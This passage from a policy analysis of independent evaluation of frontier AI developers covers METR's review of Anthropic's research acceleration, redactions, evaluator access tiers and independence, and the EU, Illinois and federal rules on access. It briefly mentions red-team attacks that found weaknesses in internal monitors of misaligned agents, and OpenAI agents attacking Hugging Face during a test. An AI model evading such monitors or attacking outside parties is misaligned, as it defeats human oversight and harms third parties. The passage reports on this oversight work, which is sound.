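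METR still published criticism of Anthropic despite the redactions. On the same day, it released a review of how the company's August risk report had covered automated research, after comparing the public version with a private one. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

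In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator with only API access could not have compared the two versions. METR had inside access, but the correction still came 113 days after the date the risk report described.

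Anthropic has not always redacted this much. METR reviewed the company's sabotage risk report in 2025 and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. In the spring 2026 pilot, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

### Checking the estimate from outside

Readers can test the part of METR's case that rests on the index. The published trend includes points for internal models, so readers can see how the estimate changes without them. They can also compare it with Epoch AI's scores for Anthropic's public models, which don't depend on Anthropic's version of the index. METR also lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which shows where a conclusion depends on undisclosed evidence.

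Future releases offer another check. If Anthropic has doubled its pace and its internal lead times stay about the same, its public models should keep improving at the faster rate. If the public trend slows instead, the internal scores may have overstated the gains, or Anthropic may be holding its best models back for longer. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its progress, but that would not be independent confirmation.

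The 80% share and the apparent absence of bottlenecks are much harder to check, because outsiders lack the records of how Anthropic's researchers achieved their gains. Even people who saw the evidence disagreed about what it meant. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them.

METR also names weaknesses in the public evidence. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify and could exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make current growth look faster. If a fair baseline were a third higher than the rate METR measured for that period, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.4.

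METR gets the same figure, 1.4, when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considers: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Progress could accelerate further as Anthropic automates more research tasks, which is a reason to expect a higher figure in future.

thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Their surprise makes it less likely that METR simply found what it was looking for. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the joint conclusions, saying that, based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the company appears to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

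Anthropic's measured progress has probably accelerated by a factor between 1.3 and 3. The claim that "AI has doubled the speed of AI research" goes beyond the evidence, because it leaves out causes other than AI and extends a result about well-specified tasks at one company to the whole field.

### Approval, redaction and the three tiers

On 14 October, three weeks before releasing its Anthropic report, METR published the terms it wants from developers. They include private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because employees may hold back in front of a manager. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the system of three access tiers that Anthropic announced on 15 October.

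At tier one, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a tier one evaluator, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. At tier two, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluator may challenge them publicly. Tier three adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those at tier two.

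METR is at tier three. Six of its employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The lack of architecture information could limit METR's work on monitoring, because METR relied on such information in the spring pilot to judge how much monitors could learn from written reasoning. Evaluators would need to know if a later design let models plan at length without writing out their reasoning.

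The table compares tier three with the terms of three earlier projects, including METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Project | Developer's power over the text | What METR could disclose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, published June 2026 | OpenAI had to review and approve the post | The approval requirement | METR |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact non-public information, except an agreed description of scope and terms | The significance of the redactions | Charnock and colleagues |
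| AI research at Anthropic, published November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted, and whether findings depended significantly on what it removed | METR |
| Tier three at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | No veto over findings on risks, incidents or practices; narrowly defined redactions | Public objections to a redaction, without revealing its content | CNA |

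When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would review the write-up only for confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

That evaluation was also an easy test of the understanding, because its main conclusions were reassuring for OpenAI. A developer's right to approve publication matters most when the findings are bad, and readers can't see a report that the developer has blocked. The November report was a harder test for Anthropic, because the conclusion was less flattering and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

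Tier three is clearly better for readers than the GPT-5.6 Sol arrangement. Its advantage over the terms of the November report is less certain and depends on what "narrowly defined" means. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed four grounds for redaction: security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity and the confidential information of third parties. McCandlish used commercial sensitivity to defend the November cuts, so many of them might be allowed under the narrower terms too. METR could object in public, but it could not describe the evidence.

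Control over publication was in dispute before Anthropic announced the tiers. Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. Another said that the problem keeps returning because information that a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be essential for judging a model's risk.

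### Who pays and who chooses

METR does its assessments unpaid and is funded by donations. In August 2026, it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. At Anthropic, METR used its free tokens mostly to analyse data. Such help can be valuable, as the AI-assisted analysis for the Hugging Face investigation cost roughly $400,000 in API credits, or about 0.6% of the new commitments. METR could probably pay for this kind of work itself, which would remove one possible source of bias.

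An evaluator can't buy access to a developer's internal data. If it depends on future invitations, it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if the company doesn't pay it. METR's record gives some reassurance. In May 2026, it criticised Anthropic's February risk report, and Anthropic still gave it deeper access three months later. Other evaluators may have less money or a weaker reputation, so METR's record doesn't show that they could criticise a developer and keep their access.

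Payment and commercial ties are a more direct problem with Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, which is also a business partner of Anthropic. Faculty's planned work includes testing whether models behave as intended, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. An unfavourable report could harm Accenture's partnership with Anthropic, which is worth far more to Accenture than the evaluation.

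Anthropic says its partnerships other than METR's are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Those limits reduce what Faculty could reveal, but they don't change the interests of its parent company, Accenture. Large consulting firms have staff and security procedures that small non-profits lack, so excluding every firm with commercial ties would leave few evaluators. A reasonable compromise is to use Faculty for tests that others can repeat and leave the main judgements about risk to an organisation without such ties. Any report by Faculty should state what Anthropic pays it and describe Accenture's dealings with Anthropic.

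Experts also told Reuters they were concerned about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. An evaluator can't fix this by refusing payment, because a developer could still pick the organisation most likely to agree with it, or invite several and give the most critical one the least access. Publishing the reasons for each choice would help, as would letting an independent body choose from a list of qualified evaluators.

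### Arrangements at OpenAI and elsewhere

In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give independent evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later made the same commitment. On 22 October, METR reported on another embedded exercise at OpenAI. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the company's system for detecting misaligned behaviour by internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise closely resembled the one at Anthropic in March, but with two people instead of one.

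OpenAI and Anthropic have both let outsiders attack their internal monitoring and publish that the attacks succeeded. No study comparable to METR's eleven-week one exists for OpenAI, so readers can't tell whether its models are improving as fast as Anthropic's. Altman's promise leaves open what evaluators may publish. Amodei was more specific, committing Anthropic to a team with "ongoing access", desks and company laptops.

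Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded assessments, which is a much weaker commitment than an agreement with a named evaluator. In October, Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face about becoming an evaluator. Hugging Face has first-hand experience of an attack by AI agents, but it also hosts models, so it has commercial interests to disclose.

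### What the contract should contain

Many of the terms below come from Charnock and colleagues, and METR's conditions also include private interviews. Outsiders rarely see the contracts, so the last column lists signs in published reports that a term may be missing. They don't prove it is missing, but they are a reason to ask the evaluator.

| Term | Purpose | Sign that it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
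| A written scope that names excluded systems and topics | Stops readers from taking a narrow review for a full one | The report lists what the evaluator saw, but no exclusions |
| Access equal to that of staff doing similar work, with reasons for any refusal | Lets the evaluator follow up surprising results | The evaluator worked only from files the developer had selected |
| Private interviews, with protection for staff who take part | Lets employees disagree with management | Managers chose the interviewees or sat in on the interviews |
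| A way to extend the work | Keeps an important question from ending with the visit | The report leaves a serious finding unexplained because time ran out |
| Publication without approval | Prevents the developer from blocking bad news | The evaluator thanks the developer for approving the text, or only the developer publishes the results |
| A closed list of grounds for redaction | Protects secrets without protecting reputations | The developer may remove "any non-public information" |
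| The right to mark redactions, state their effect and object to them | Shows readers which conclusions they can't check | The report has no redaction statement |
| A deadline for the developer's review | Keeps findings from going out of date | Months pass between the end of the work and publication, with no explanation |
| No exit clause, or a duty to disclose its use | Exposes a developer that withdraws to avoid publication | The developer announces an assessment and no findings ever appear |
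| Disclosure of payments, free credits and business ties | Lets readers judge the evaluator's interests | The report doesn't state who paid for the work |
| Legal protection for agreed tests and for whistleblowing | Lets evaluators run realistic attacks and report serious dangers | The evaluator avoided a relevant test for legal reasons |
| A named person who must respond, and a route to the board | Makes it harder to ignore a finding | The next report describes the same weakness, and the developer has published no plan to fix it |

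## Which rules oblige developers to give access

Most outside evaluators get access to frontier models because a developer agrees to it. As of early December 2026, the EU could demand access to general-purpose models on its market, and Illinois had passed a law requiring yearly audits of large developers from 2028. No American law required developers to let outsiders test their models. Neither the EU nor Illinois had created a clear right to test a model that never leaves the company.

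### Disclosure, audit and testing

A duty to disclose requires a developer to publish or report information it produced itself. A duty to undergo a compliance audit requires it to hire an outsider to check whether it followed certain rules, which may include rules it wrote. A duty to allow testing requires it to let outsiders run the model to find out what the model can do.

According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the Illinois audit moves companies from documenting how they manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work. But an auditor can confirm that a developer ran all its planned tests without learning whether those tests could have detected a dangerous ability.

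Brundage and colleagues use the word "audit" in a broader sense, for work that checks a developer's claims and also evaluates its systems against outside standards, with deep access to non-public information. A developer could pass the Illinois audit without having been audited in this sense.

The table gives the position in early December 2026, including one federal bill that Congress has not passed.

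| Rule | Who must the developer let in? | To what? | When? | Does it cover internal-only models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission or experts it appoints | General-purpose models on the EU market | On request, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Generally not |
| EU Code of Practice (developers choose whether to sign) | Qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Signatories' models with systemic risk | Before release and afterwards | Generally not |
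| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Nobody | – | – | The developer sends its own risk assessments to the state |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, in their 2025 versions | Nobody | – | – | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Materials about its frontier models | Every year from 2028 | Yes, but with no stated right to test them |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill), compliance audit | An auditor the developer hires | Records, staff and systems | Every year, starting within a year of enactment | Yes, as part of the developer's own framework |
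| FRONTIER Act (federal bill), verification | A verifier with a government licence | Records, staff and systems of the very largest developers | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | Yes |
| Agreements with CAISI and AISI | The government institute | Models the developer offers | Usually before release | Only if the developer offers them |
| White House accord | An external auditor | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

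### The EU's power to evaluate models

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can do this when a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

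This is the strongest right of access in force, but the Commission doesn't have to use it, so many models may never undergo such an evaluation. The Act's preamble also excludes models that a developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer that uses an unreleased model to build or run its public products may find it harder to rely on this exclusion.

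The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. That requirement comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments that signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The Code also provides for outside access to models after release, including to a version with fewer safeguards if one exists.

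A signatory can do without external evaluators in two situations:

- The new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full risk assessment.
- The developer searched early, for example through a public call, and could not find anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similar models is more troubling because the developer makes the comparison. If the developer's tests miss a new ability, the model will look much like its predecessor, and the outside test that might have found the ability won't take place.

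The Code also does not specify how much access is enough. It calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The proposed levels AL1 to AL3 are meant to make those terms concrete.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027. Neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois SB 315 does, but the three laws are otherwise very similar (DLA Piper, 2026). All three require developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report on their models, and to send risk assessments and reports of serious incidents to the state.

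California's SB 813 and AB 1405 mainly concern who may audit AI. In their 2025 versions, SB 813 offered developers voluntary certification by state-approved private bodies, and AB 1405 required AI auditors to register with the state. Neither bill obliged developers to open their models to testing. The final text of either bill may differ, since legislators often amend bills heavily.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit rule to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

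The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and forbid notes or copies. The law doesn't mention letting the auditor query a model, and an auditor would have a weak case for arguing that "materials" includes such access.

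Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets, information protected by another law, and anything whose release would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These grounds are narrower than "any non-public information", which Anthropic could remove from METR's November report. But trade secrets could still cover much of the same evidence, and the developer decides what to redact.

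The developer may pay the auditor, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result and neither has a financial interest in the other. It is unclear whether a business partnership, such as the one between Anthropic and the owner of its evaluator Faculty, would count as a financial interest.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $3 million penalty is 0.6% of that revenue, so it is a much weaker deterrent than the EU's penalties.

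### The FRONTIER Act

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the federal FRONTIER Act on 23 July (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill with Democrat Lori Trahan and four other representatives.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, includes a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois, but would give the auditor "timely access to all materials, records, personnel, systems". An auditor could therefore interview engineers and perhaps ask to test a model, though the bill doesn't require either.

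For the very largest developers, the bill adds continuous review by an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's protections are adequate, as well as whether the developer followed its own framework. The review explicitly covers catastrophic risks from internal use.

To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. It could then argue that running those benchmarks on an internal model is reasonably necessary for its work. It would send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back an unfavourable one. Each report must describe any significant limits on the verifier's access.

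The bill counts revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

| Outside review | Revenue | AI development spending |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly compliance audit | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Continuous verification | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Both conditions must hold, so a company that spent $20 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would escape both kinds of review. This is odd for a bill that covers internal use, because a company that doesn't release its best models may have little to sell.

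Verification would also start slowly. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if the department issued that licence on day 180, a developer could wait until day 545. The first report might take another six months, which would put it about two years after enactment. With a 120-day doubling time, the best time horizon would double about six times in that period.

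Congress seems unlikely to pass the bill in its present form. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws that offer more protection, but no new bill text had followed a week later.

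*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

The dispute over state powers will probably continue. In a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), an industry representative asked for one national standard, while a Utah legislator wanted states to remain free to respond to new risks. Illinois has already said it will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law also requires independent audits.

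### Voluntary agreements and what happens if a company withdraws

CAISI and AISI can't compel developers to hand over a model. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a US executive order from early June 2026 asks for early access to models.

Developers' own safety policies also leave them plenty of discretion. Charnock and colleagues quote policies under which Anthropic and Google DeepMind use outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI uses them "when available and feasible".

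On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. That description could cover external auditors who test a company's models as well as those who only read its documents.

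If a company withdraws from the accord or stops giving an institute early access, it will probably face criticism, but no law penalises it for doing so. The institute can still test the public version after release, though with the customer safeguards in place. If the company never releases the model, the institute cannot test it. A company's private contract with an evaluator may provide stronger remedies.

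The government could also end the arrangement. FedScoop notes that Congress has not formally authorised CAISI, so a future administration could close it or change its work more easily than if it had legal protection. The draft Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act grew, would have established CAISI in law with $100 million a year for three years. Funding would help CAISI test more models, but it would not oblige developers to provide them.

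A company that leaves the EU Code remains subject to the AI Act. It must show by other means that it complies, and the Commission can still evaluate its models. But it is no longer bound by the Code's commitment to use external evaluators.

### Complying without an outside test

Suppose that in 2028 a large developer sells Model A and keeps a much stronger Model B for its own researchers. It could comply with the Illinois law as follows:

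1. The developer publishes its framework. The law requires it to describe its approach to using third parties, so it writes that outsiders test models before public release and that its own staff assess internal ones.
2. It publishes a transparency report when it releases Model A, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Model B needs no report, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party.
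3. Every three months, it sends the state a summary of its own assessment of the risks from using Model B. The public can't obtain these summaries through freedom-of-information requests.
4. The auditor reads the framework and the internal assessments, confirms that staff did what the framework promised, and reports that the company has substantially complied.

The developer has disclosed the required information and passed its audit, but no outsider has prompted Model B. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the developer can still make an honest mistake. If its staff used a poor scaffold and underestimated Model B's capabilities, the auditor would still confirm that they followed the procedure, even though it gave the wrong answer.

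Inviting evaluators to test Model B would not require a transparency report either, because the Illinois definition of deployment excludes access given mainly for research or evaluation. A developer therefore can't cite that reporting duty as a reason to keep evaluators out.

Stricter proposals can also fail to cover Model B. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to submit powerful models for government testing before putting them on the market. That requirement would not apply to a model that is never put on the market.

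Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. It covers only systems that a company offers to third parties and incidents that occur outside structured testing. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which Broadband Breakfast notes began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

### Should access be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory access is that developers have too much control over voluntary evaluations. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Publishing more information would not solve this, because some details should stay confidential and others need expert interpretation. A legal right of access would let an evaluator see this information without depending on the developer's goodwill.

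A common rule would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of acting alone. In CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*, Representative Brian Fitzpatrick argues that companies want Congress to regulate them because they fear losing ground to rivals that don't restrict themselves. OpenAI partly supports a common rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's June proposal to write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, override the states and strengthen CAISI. But copying the Illinois audit nationwide would leave Model B untested.

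Charnock and colleagues point out that on-site inspections are common in banking, meat production and nuclear power. The comparison supports letting inspectors into AI companies, but those industries have had decades to develop their standards, while AI evaluators still disagree about basic matters such as how to score a model that cheats.

This is also the best argument against a broad legal duty. A law that prescribes particular tests could keep weak ones in use for years. Even Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, warn that audits could become "a checkbox exercise". Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted licensed verifiers, argues that the FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because competing verifiers can improve their methods. But a developer may prefer the least demanding verifier. The Commerce Department could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, though perhaps only after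 the verifier's failure had become obvious.

There are also too few qualified evaluators to review every large developer continuously. If the law requires more reviews than good evaluators can do, less capable firms will do the rest. The EU Code avoids this problem by making an exception for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator, but this means fewer outside tests when evaluators are scarce.

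Developers worry about leaks and the staff time that evaluations take. In their January paper on access, Charnock and colleagues respond that companies often accept outside assessments without being legally required to, so the benefits may outweigh these drawbacks. That is weak evidence about compulsory access, because a company that volunteers can choose the evaluator and refuse the most intrusive requests. A legal minimum might also make developers less willing to offer more, such as the employee-like access that METR has at Anthropic.

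These objections are much weaker against a narrow duty. A law could require only the largest developers to let a government institute or licensed evaluator test their strongest model in internal use. Testing on the developer's premises would reduce the risk of leaks, and covering only a few companies would limit the number of evaluators needed. The evaluator should choose the tests, so the law doesn't have to name them. The size threshold should depend on spending or computing power alone, which would close the FRONTIER Act's gap for companies with little revenue.

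A right to test also does little good if nobody has to act on the results. Fathom's main criticism of the FRONTIER Act is that it gives the government too few ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.
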